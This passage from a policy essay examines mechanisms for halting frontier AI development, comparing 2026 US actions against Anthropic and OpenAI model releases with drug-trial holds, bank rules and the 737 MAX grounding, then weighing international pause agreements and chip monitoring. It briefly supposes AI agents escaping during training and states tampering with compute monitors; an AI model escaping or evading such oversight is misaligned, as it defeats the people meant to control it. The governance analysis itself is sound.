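While Anthropic was negotiating, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. It had been discussing the launch with the administration since before the order against Anthropic, and Altman spoke to Lutnick about it on 24 June, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Two days later, OpenAI gave the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that it was doing this at the government's request and did not want such a process to become "the long-term default".

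CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July, thirteen days after the limited launch. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had given the company a green light. A White House official denied this, saying "No such permission is required or granted". But a week earlier, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), Lutnick had written that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

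Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI called its case voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. But OpenAI received the request within two weeks of seeing what had happened to a competitor. In July, Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary route.

A request like this has advantages over an order. Officials tested GPT-5.6 before most people had access to it, rather than recalling it afterwards, and no customer lost a service. But OpenAI had no order to challenge in court, and officials did not have to give reasons or say what result would satisfy them. According to CNA, Altman said extensive testing was "not a bad idea" but he disliked "the government picking the customers".

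### Drug trials

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires something close to a licence for experiments. A company that wants to test a new drug on people must first send the agency its laboratory and animal results, the plan for the trial and details of the doctors who will run it. Under federal regulations, the trial may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects and imposes a "clinical hold", which bars the company from giving anyone the drug.

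The agency can order a hold if the trial would expose volunteers to an unreasonable and significant risk, or if the company has supplied too little information to judge the risk. The same power covers trials already under way. Officials can impose a hold by telephone, but they must explain it in writing within 30 days. Once the company has answered every objection, the agency has 30 days to reply. If officials miss this deadline, the trial stays on hold until they give permission to restart.

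The agency uses this power sparingly. *Investigational New Drug applications* (Lapteva and Pariser, 2016) studied a year of new applications and found that the agency put about 9 per cent of them on hold. At that rate, a regulator reviewing 37 frontier training runs a year would stop about three.

A trial can go badly wrong even when regulators have these powers. In September 1999, Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The Justice Department later alleged that earlier volunteers had suffered toxic reactions serious enough that the trial's own rules required it to end, and that the researchers had misrepresented these results to the FDA. In 2005, two of the institutions involved paid about $1 million in total to settle the case without admitting the allegations. If the allegations were correct, there was a clear trigger for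 stopping the trial and the FDA had full authority to do so, but officials did not act in time because the researchers did not tell them what was happening.

This system would suit the start of a training run better than its later stages. A drug's chemical composition stays the same between the application and the first dose, but a model changes throughout training. Drug researchers can begin with a low dose in a few volunteers, and an early mistake usually harms only those volunteers. An AI agent that escapes during training can affect outsiders immediately. Drug companies also have a strong reason not to deceive the FDA, because they need its approval to sell the finished product. No AI regulator would have that leverage at first, and an AI company might never need approval for a model it used only internally.

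### Failing banks

In the 1980s, American bank regulators let hundreds of insolvent savings institutions stay open in the hope that they would recover. Many of them made riskier loans instead, and the clean-up cost taxpayers about $124 billion. In 1991 Congress responded with "prompt corrective action", a rule meant to stop regulators from hesitating. It bases what regulators must do on a bank's capital, which is the owners' money that absorbs losses.

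As the bank's capital shrinks, it faces more restrictions. It must first limit its growth and submit a plan to restore its capital. If its tangible equity falls to 2 per cent of its assets or less, the regulator has 90 days to place it in receivership or justify doing something else. The trigger is a published number, and a statute requires the regulator to act on it.

The rule performed poorly in its first severe test. The Government Accountability Office (2011), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Bank Regulation* that more than 300 banks had failed since the crisis began, costing the deposit insurance fund almost $60 billion. Every bank that failed after going through prompt corrective action for low capital caused the fund a loss. As a share of assets, these losses were similar to those from failed banks that had not gone through the process.

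Capital was a poor early warning because a bank reports a loss only when it admits that a loan has gone bad, so its capital can look healthy until shortly before it fails. Examiners had often noticed earlier signs, such as weak management or too many property loans, but did not act on them consistently. The auditors recommended adding triggers that would take effect sooner. They also reported that regulators valued the rule because it made closures more orderly and encouraged banks to raise capital. Nobody knows how large the losses would have been without it.

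Silicon Valley Bank officially counted as well capitalised until it collapsed in March 2023, after customers had withdrawn more than $40 billion in a single day. The Federal Reserve's review found that its supervisors had seen weaknesses at the bank but had not made it fix them quickly enough. Credit Suisse failed the same month. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the Swiss regulator had expressed concern for years and used many of its broad powers, but never the strongest.

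Any AI law with a trigger based on deaths or financial damage would have the same defect as the capital rule, probably in a worse form, because the figure would be accurate but late. Bank supervisors can at least rely on accounting rules that every bank follows, while AI companies have no equivalent measure of how dangerous their models are. But a closed bank seldom reopens, whereas a company can resume a halted training run from a saved copy, so an AI regulator could justify acting on weaker evidence than a bank regulator needs.

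### The Boeing 737 MAX

A new type of aircraft may not carry passengers in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified its design. The agency lacks the staff to check every part, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft best, but the manufacturer pays them.

Software on Boeing's 737 MAX could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading, and Boeing assumed that pilots would react to a fault within four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), which investigated the aircraft's certification, found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator, a delay that would have been catastrophic in flight. Four Boeing employees with authority to act for the FAA knew of this result, but the committee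 found no evidence that any of them had told the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 per cent of the Boeing respondents in such roles said they had experienced undue pressure.

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. The FAA told pilots how to deal with a faulty sensor but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In December the agency estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. Officials believed their warning to pilots would keep the risk low enough in the meantime. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people.

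China grounded the aircraft the next day, and European regulators followed on 12 March. That evening the FAA still said it had found "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". It grounded the aircraft on the 13th, after satellite data and wreckage suggested that the two crashes had similar causes. This was three days after the second crash and four and a half months after the first.

The FAA handled the return to service much better. It kept the aircraft grounded for 20 months and published its requirements, including new software and new pilot training. Foreign regulators did their own checks. Boeing lost billions of dollars and could not shorten the process by promising to do better.

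The FAA hesitated to ground the aircraft partly because of where it placed the burden of proof. Boeing had to show that the aircraft was safe before the FAA would certify it. After certification, the FAA wanted evidence that the aircraft was unsafe before it would act, even though some of the original proof of safety came from Boeing, which had withheld a vital test. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if it approved a training run at the start and then required new proof of danger to halt it.

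Aviation regulators can also learn from accidents, but an AI regulator could not safely wait for one. Investigators recovered flight recorders, compared two crashes and traced them to one design. If the worst fears about AI are right, there might be no second accident to learn from. An AI regulator would have to rely on near misses instead, which are easier to explain away.

| Stop | Trigger | Who decides | Default | Result |
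|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | None published | Commerce secretary | Allowed until the letter arrived | Access ended within hours and returned after 19 days |
| Clinical hold | Unreasonable risk, or too little information to judge it | FDA | Forbidden for 30 days, then allowed unless the agency objects | Stops some trials before anyone takes the drug, but depends on honest reports later |
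| Prompt corrective action | A bank's capital falling below fixed ratios | Federal bank regulators | Allowed until capital falls | More orderly closures, but heavy losses after 2008 |
| 737 MAX grounding | An unsafe condition, in the agency's judgement | FAA | Forbidden until certification, then allowed | Came after a second crash and lasted 20 months |

### Why some stops worked

Poor information explains much of what went wrong. The researchers in Pennsylvania allegedly misreported what they knew, and Boeing's staff apparently kept the simulator result from the FAA. In both cases, the people who had the crucial evidence worked for the organisation that wanted to continue. Lutnick acted on a report from Amazon, and outsiders still cannot tell how thoroughly his department checked it. A right of access for inspectors would have helped in all three cases. Access alone would not have been enough,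 since bank examiners had a good deal of it before 2008 and often failed to act on what they found.

The default may therefore matter as much as the evidence. On 11 March 2019, nobody knew whether the two crashes had the same cause. An official applying the FDA's test would have grounded the aircraft because there was too little information to judge the risk. The FAA let it keep flying for the same reason. A default of no protects the public when officials hesitate, but it also holds companies up whenever the regulator is slow. The FDA limits this delay by letting a new trial begin if its staff don't respond within 30 days. A 30-day wait would take up about 60 per cent of the typical gap between a leading AI company's releases.

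A rule for lifting a stop helps both sides. A drug company receives a list of objections to answer, and a weak bank knows how much capital it must raise. An official who can lift an order at will can ask for almost anything in return. Anthropic had no list of objections to answer, so it had to negotiate, and it ended up with obligations covering its future models as well as the jailbreak.

These lessons come from a handful of cases. Rosenbacke and colleagues provide a broader cross-check, a list of fifty older mechanisms for saying no, including the Roman veto, ship quarantine and the two keys needed to launch a nuclear missile. They code each one by the questions about control it illustrates. Fourteen concern who inside an organisation can refuse, thirteen concern who checks the decision from outside, and ten concern whether checking can keep pace with the work. Eight concern all three questions,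 and the other five concern why the answers must be public.

The list supports the emphasis on independence and timing, but only loosely. Rosenbacke and colleagues chose the examples, which they call "purely illustrative", to illustrate these principles, so we should expect the principles to recur. The coding does not show whether a mechanism worked. The 737 MAX, a failure, has the same code as the NASA programme in which a separate team checks software that could kill astronauts. The coding also blurs the difference between advice and a veto. The entries include the Catholic Church's devil's advocate, who argued against candidates for sainthood but could not reject them, and a Swedish council of judges that comments on draft laws but cannot stop them.

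Rosenbacke and colleagues also claim that almost every mechanism began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. The list includes clear exceptions, such as the missile inspections that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to in 1987. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.

### Capture

Regulators sometimes come to serve the industry they supervise, a problem known as regulatory capture. Opponents of hard stops cite it as a reason to doubt that officials would use them properly. One example is the Office of Thrift Supervision, the federal agency that oversaw American savings banks until 2011. It was funded by fees from those banks, and Washington Mutual, the largest, supplied between 12 and 15 per cent of its revenue. A bank could also move to another regulator by changing its charter, and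 the agency would then lose its fees. Senate investigators found that the agency had identified serious problems at Washington Mutual for years without forcing the bank to correct them. The bank collapsed in 2008, and Congress voted in 2010 to abolish the agency.

AI regulators would face similar pressure because they need the companies' expertise and computing power. OpenAI staff stayed in Washington while CAISI tested GPT-5.6. Anthropic has promised teams of employees and a "significant compute allocation" to help the government with testing and research. These arrangements probably make the tests better, but an agency that needed the companies' engineers and chips to understand and test a model would find it awkward to order one of those companies to stop.

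The companies are also helping to write the standards. Anthropic is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, partly to give governments an agreed basis for deciding when to act. One of its four criteria is how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond what existing tools can already do. By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, that jailbreak would have scored very low. The criterion is sensible, and any competent regulator might have chosen it, but Anthropic has a conflict of interest in proposing a test for future recalls because the government recalled its own product.

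NASA's programme suggests a stricter standard, because its checkers have their own technical team, managers and budget. Boeing's authorised employees had none of these. The Office of Thrift Supervision had its own managers, but its budget depended on the banks. CAISI has public money and government managers, so it is weakest in technical independence. Congress could address this by funding the agency's own computing power and salaries closer to those at AI companies.

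Compulsory fees from the whole industry would also be safer than contributions that a company can withdraw. The FDA gets a large part of its budget from drug companies' fees and has been accused of being too close to them, but no company can punish it for a clinical hold by choosing another regulator. Rosenbacke and colleagues would add fixed terms for supervisors and a waiting period before supervisors could join a company they had overseen. They would also require supervisors to record decisions not to act, so that a reviewer could examine them. The FAA's decision in December 2018 to let the 737 MAX keep flying shows why such records would be valuable, because the public did not learn of the analysis behind it until many months later.

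None of this is a reason to leave decisions with the company. Boeing's employees failed as checkers because they weren't independent enough of the manufacturer, and a company that judges its own training runs is even less independent.

### Political misuse

Officials might also use a stop to punish an opponent or help a friend. The timing of the June order was suspicious. The Indian Express reported that in March the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, after the company insisted that the military should not use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Three months later, another department in the same administration forced the company's best models off the market. A person close to the company, quoted in Dawn's report, said the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

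Other evidence suggests a security motive. Amazon, which supplied the report, is one of Anthropic's largest investors and had no obvious wish to see it harmed. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its release, even though OpenAI was on better terms with the administration. Lutnick lifted the order in under three weeks, once Anthropic had changed its safeguards. The motive may have been security, politics or both, but it is hard to tell because the government published neither a trigger for the order nor the evidence behind it.

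Private influence can encourage or discourage a stop. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before the order. In 2019, Boeing's chief executive called President Trump to vouch for the 737 MAX the day before the United States grounded it, according to press reports at the time. A well-connected company may persuade a politician not to order a stop that is needed, although people who fear political misuse usually have unwarranted stops in mind.

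Supporters of hard stops can reply that politicians already have the means to interfere, as the June order shows. Lutnick used an existing export statute in a way nobody had tried before, so he did not need a new AI law. A narrow law with a written trigger, equal treatment for all companies and a duty to publish reasons would leave less room for favouritism than present arrangements. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee that questioned Kessler, complained that officials increasingly make policy through private letters to individual companies. The reply is persuasive only if the new law replaces the older powers or limits their use. Otherwise an official who could not satisfy the written trigger might send a company a letter under the older powers instead.

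### What courts can do about a short stop

Anthropic might have had a strong case against the June order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. The department had also told companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which implies that existing law does not cover it. The department also based the order's worldwide restriction partly on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries.

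Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, but one of its customers went to court. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, asked a federal judge on 23 June to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Lutnick lifted the order seven days later, which removed most of the reason for a judge to rule on it.

The government can escape a ruling in this way even after years of litigation. An applicant for arms export licences had lost in a lower court and was appealing when the State Department told it in 2007 that the department would end its policy of refusing them. The federal appeals court in Washington then dismissed the appeal as moot, because there was no longer a live dispute, and cancelled the lower court's judgment (D.C. Circuit (2007)). This left no judgment standing on whether the original refusals had been lawful.

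American courts can rule on a dispute that has already ended if it was too short to litigate and is likely to recur. Lutnick wrote in his letter of 26 June that he might adjust the restrictions again, which would help a challenger argue that the dispute could recur. Congress could provide more certainty by requiring a court to rule on every AI stop order, even after the order expires. Officials would then know that a judge would eventually examine their evidence, and companies would learn what the law allows.

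Banking law shows how courts can review a stop without delaying it. When the federal regulator puts a national bank into receivership, the bank has 30 days to challenge the decision in court, but the receiver takes charge immediately. This is harsh on a bank that wins, since most of its customers will have left. A company that won a similar case over a training run could resume the run, although its competitors might have moved ahead by then.

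## Does a stop in one country hold when others continue?

No American court or regulator can make a Chinese company wait. The Center for American Progress quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who rejected a pause for this reason on 8 September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Some Democrats also worry about losing the race to China. Lawfare quotes Senator Chuck Schumer's warning that if America falls behind on AI, "we will fall behind everywhere".

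If the United States forbade a dangerous training run, the company might move it abroad, a foreign rival might do the same work a few months later, or someone might build on a model that anyone can download. The dangerous model would then exist anyway, perhaps with weaker safeguards, and the United States would have given up its lead for nothing. Governments would face the same choice as the two companies in the earlier game, but with no authority above them to punish the one that continues.

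Bessent does not apply this argument consistently. Later in September he said of the AI companies that "they can slow down anytime they want to", according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. But if American companies slowed down voluntarily, China would gain as much ground as if a law had slowed them.

The objection also depends on what people fear. A stop would start to shrink America's lead on the first day, which matters to people who mainly want America to stay ahead. Those who fear losing control of AI care more about when the first dangerous model appears, whoever builds it. American companies are in front, so stopping them would delay that date even if China never stopped.

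### Moving the runs abroad

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that the weights of the largest downloadable models take up only about a terabyte. That fits on a portable drive, so a company could send a half-trained model abroad in an afternoon, but it would struggle to find enough chips there to finish training. Most AI chips are in American data centres, but the number in smaller countries is growing quickly, so this obstacle will shrink.

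Researchers in San Francisco can start a training run in Malaysia over the internet without moving there, and current American policy allows for this. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced that exporters would need a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the rule exempts companies with headquarters in the United States because its purpose is to keep Chinese companies from using American chips in other countries. If a hard stop applied only to data centres in the United States, American companies could use this exemption to avoid it by training abroad.

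Congress could close this gap by making the stop apply to a company wherever it trains, and by ending the exemption for any company under a stop. The company would then have to move its headquarters and many of its staff abroad to escape, and it would still need chips whose export the US government controls. Individual researchers could leave more easily and take what they know to a foreign employer. Still, relocation is the easiest escape for the government to block, since it can regulate both the company and most of the hardware.

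### A foreign developer catches up

An American stop would have no legal force over a Chinese company that trains models in China. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at about four to eight months and estimates that China would take roughly a year to catch up if the United States halted. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they stopped Chinese developers from evading chip controls and copying American models. Anthropic competes with those developers, so it has an interest in both measures.

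A shortage of chips slows China down. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of the Nvidia chips they could legally buy while they tried to develop their own, and that they were "probably many years behind" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But the shortage also gives them a reason to use chips more efficiently. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes how they have used better algorithms and engineering to make up for less computing power. They would keep those skills during an American stop.

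Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* suggests that Chinese leaders are in a different race from the one American politicians describe, accepting a gap of one to two years in the models themselves and hoping to win by putting AI into robots, drones and weapons sooner. This is a blogger's interpretation of Chinese strategy. Even if it is right, Chinese companies would eventually pass American ones if American models stopped improving, without having to speed up.

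### Models that anyone can download

Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out that nobody can recall published weights. Lawmakers therefore also have to account for models that are already public. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models trailed the leading ones by about four months. If a stop halted American frontier training in January and that gap held, anyone could download a model of similar ability to the best American ones by about May.

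A limit on training would do little about models that already exist. Barnett notes that a model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a cluster of a few. An authority trying to keep people from using such a model would have to watch a vast number of small computers instead of a few large data centres. It could punish an American company for publishing dangerous weights but could not stop a Chinese company from publishing them.

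Foreign progress affects the capability level at which lawmakers should halt training. If they halt it just below a dangerous level, a foreign developer four months behind could soon pass that level and publish the result. A domestic stop would have to begin early enough to leave time to persuade other governments to join.

The four-month figure is an average over general abilities, so open models may be closer to the frontier in some dangerous skills and further behind in others. The gap might also widen during a stop, because some open-model developers learn from the American companies that would have paused.

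### When a stop at home slows rivals too

AI Futures Project answers the objection mainly by arguing that American progress helps China. If American companies paused, Chinese companies would have weaker models to copy and less valuable secrets to steal.

Much of the copying is done by distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, a speaker named McGuire describes developers sending a rival's model hundreds of thousands or millions of queries. He says Kimi K3, a Chinese model, often identifies itself as Anthropic's Claude. The think tank CNAS (2026) explains that distillation makes stealing weights unnecessary and saves Chinese developers' scarce computing power. Once one of them has copied an American model's abilities, the others can copy from its model.

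If American companies stopped completely, a rival would catch up after L ÷ s months. Here L is the American lead in months, at the pace both sides have kept so far, and s is the share of that pace the rival could keep up without new American work to copy.

| American lead | Rival keeps its full pace | Rival keeps three quarters | Rival keeps half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 5.3 months | 8 months |
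| 6 months | 6 months | 8 months | 12 months |
| 8 months | 8 months | 10.7 months | 16 months |

AI Futures Project's estimate that the lead would last a year is consistent with a six-month lead over a rival that slows to half its pace. If Chinese efficiency gains let the rival keep 90% of its pace, the same lead would last less than seven months.

So the reply holds only if copying accounts for a large share of Chinese progress. The White House and the leading American companies say Chinese developers distil on a massive scale, but they have a stake in the claim. A model that calls itself Claude was probably trained on Claude's answers, but this does not show how much that training improved it.

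American companies would presumably keep selling their existing models during a stop, and Chinese rivals could keep learning from them for months. China's slowdown would therefore begin later than America's, once those rivals had nothing left to copy.

AI Futures Project says American companies' security is far from good enough to keep out a hostile state. If Chinese spies stole the best unreleased model on the first day of a stop, the United States would lose its lead. But without a stop, they might steal a much stronger model later. The group thinks the United States could end up with a larger lead if its companies slowed down while they improved their security.

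The group expects a stop by the United States alone to gain at most a year or so. The stop would also depend on China, because the group would have American companies speed up again if China were about to take the lead. Companies could not waive the stop themselves, but they would know that the government might lift it, so they would keep their chips and staff ready. The government would also need a good estimate of Chinese capabilities, because a false report of a breakthrough could end the stop.

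### An agreement to cover everyone

AI Futures Project thinks an international agreement could gain years or even decades. Scher and colleagues proposed one in 2025, and Barnett uses it as the model for his own analysis. Its central measure is a ban on training runs above a set amount of compute, and the other measures are meant to make that ban enforceable.

| Measure | Purpose |
|---|---|
| A limit on training compute | Prevent anyone from creating a catastrophically dangerous model |
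| Moving all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres | Leave nowhere to do a large run in secret |
| Monitoring the chips themselves | Detect forbidden training and tampering |
| Tracking chip production | Make sure new chips go only to monitored centres |
| Restricting some AI research | Keep people from learning to train dangerous models below the limit |
| International inspection | Let each country see that its rivals are complying |

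A country that joined would give up stronger models, but its people and businesses could keep using today's models, because the proposal assumes that these are not catastrophically dangerous.

The agreement focuses on training because containing a finished model is much harder. Developers keep many copies of a model's weights while they train it, so a country that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to its rivals that no copy remained.

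### How governments could lose the option

Barnett asks whether governments could still stop AI development if they later decided it was too dangerous. Under the regime he describes, they would need to know where the chips are, and training a dangerous model would have to take more chips than anyone could hide. They would also have to act before somebody had built such a model, and their leaders would have to be willing to stop and to let rivals check that they had. He identifies 15 ways one of these conditions could cease to hold.

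| What governments need | What erodes it | How easily governments could recover it |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the hardware | Smuggling, chip sales to many small buyers, a wider spread of chip factories, and tampering with monitors | Difficult, except that they could repair weak monitoring |
| Dangerous training that needs large, visible clusters | More efficient algorithms, new kinds of AI, and training spread over many small sites | Difficult or almost impossible |
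| No dangerous model in existence | Companies racing to automate AI research, and published or stolen weights | Almost impossible |
| Leaders willing to act | Dependence on AI, company lobbying, refusal of inspections, weak enforcement and war | Mixed |

Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, a wider range than the factor of 3 to 6 used earlier. At the upper end, an agreement that left small clusters unmonitored could fail within a year or two, so he thinks any stop lasting more than a few months would need restrictions on research.

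Those restrictions might work at first. Few people can advance the frontier, so other countries might notice if several of these researchers vanished into a secret programme. Inspectors could also interview them regularly. But if AI systems learn to do the research themselves, watching researchers will achieve much less. This is one reason Barnett would stop the automation of AI research before it succeeds.

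He rates five of the 15 changes as almost impossible to reverse, including the release of a dangerous model and the discovery of better algorithms. He rates four as reversible, and three of those are political: companies' influence, states' refusal of inspections and a lack of deterrence. A government that refuses inspections today could accept them after a serious accident, but by then a dangerous model might be on thousands of computers. This is a good reason to prepare before anyone has agreed to stop.

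The paper is less helpful on how soon governments must act, because Barnett gives no probabilities or dates and accepts that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. He has also written with Scher about how to halt dangerous AI work, so the paper is not an independent test of the agreement. The danger from scattered hardware may be easier to reverse than he suggests, because old chips lose value as better ones appear. A government that controlled new production could gradually regain control over most of the useful computing power.

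His recommendations are less burdensome than a stop and would not limit any training run. Governments would record where AI chips are, fit new chips with location trackers, encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips, and pay for research into monitoring.

American chip policy partly undermines this plan. Barnett wants chip production to stay concentrated so that inspectors can track every new chip. Restrictions on sales to China may protect the American lead, but they also encourage China to build its own supply chain. An agreement would then have to cover Chinese factories that foreign inspectors know less well.

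### Checking on a rival

A country that complied would still have to prove it. Military data centres are the hardest case, because a government may be unwilling to let its main rival inspect them even if they contain nothing forbidden. Governments that expected an agreement might also hoard chips. Barnett suggests that satellite images, electricity use and sales records could reveal some of this without an inspector entering a secret site. These methods would be better at finding a huge data centre than a modest stockpile of chips.

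The START treaties are a precedent for intrusive checks between enemies, since they let the United States and the Soviet Union monitor each other's nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Missiles are easier to count than forbidden computations, though, because the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for customers. Monitors would have to tell these uses apart without exposing company secrets, and resist tampering by a state. Barnett says the existing work must first get beyond prototypes.

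If neither side trusted the monitors, both could switch their chips off and let the other's inspectors confirm it. This would be easy to check, but they would lose all the benefits of the models running on those chips. AI Futures Project thinks that without preparation, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a time. With reliable monitors, countries would therefore give up much less during an international stop.

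Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, is more pessimistic. He compares AI control with earlier arms control on eight points, including verification, the cost of entry and the overlap between civilian and military uses, and finds AI harder to control than nuclear weapons on all of them. He cites the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years while diplomats discussed limits on such weapons.

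The drone comparison is weak evidence about a peacetime agreement, because two countries at war have a much stronger reason to keep arming. Dasdan's claim that entry is cheap also fits frontier training poorly while a leading model needs tens of thousands of chips, though it would fit better if algorithms kept improving. His point that commercial and military uses overlap is stronger, since a government that gave up more capable models would lose both kinds of advantage.

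Even if inspections caught every violation, countries would still have to enforce the agreement. A company that breaks a domestic law can lose its licence or its chips. If a country breaks the agreement, the others could impose trade sanctions, cut off its chip supply or, in extreme cases, attack its data centres. Barnett expects that leaders who are frightened enough to stop their own AI work will also be frightened enough to enforce the agreement. This is plausible when the violator is a small country that imports its chips. A threat to bomb data centres in China or the United States would be much less believable, because both have nuclear weapons.

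Enforcement matters less if both governments would rather stop together than win. Each would then mainly need to see that the other had stopped, as in the assurance game. Neither government has publicly stated this preference.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI in late September, after President Xi Jinping visited Washington. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly the same. Officials would "exchange views on risks and benefits", meet again in November and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American announcement uses President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence".

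On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests could eventually help the two countries agree on what should trigger a stop. If an agent from one country escaped, the incident channel could be used to warn the other, but only after somebody had noticed the escape.

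Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Even a binding version would restrict only military use of AI, so both countries could keep training models of any size.

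Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but this is a single news aggregator's account, and Bessent described only the understanding on military use.

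Neither government is known to have agreed to limit the training of AI models, whether by capping compute, allowing inspections of data centres or promising to pause. VOA reports that Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology.

The dialogue could still become more useful if officials had the means to continue it between summits. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies that can test models, define thresholds and authorise the next steps, the leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process". Barnett proposes that the two countries start by telling each other where their large AI data centres are and how capable their unreleased models are. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where AsiaOne expects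 them to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.
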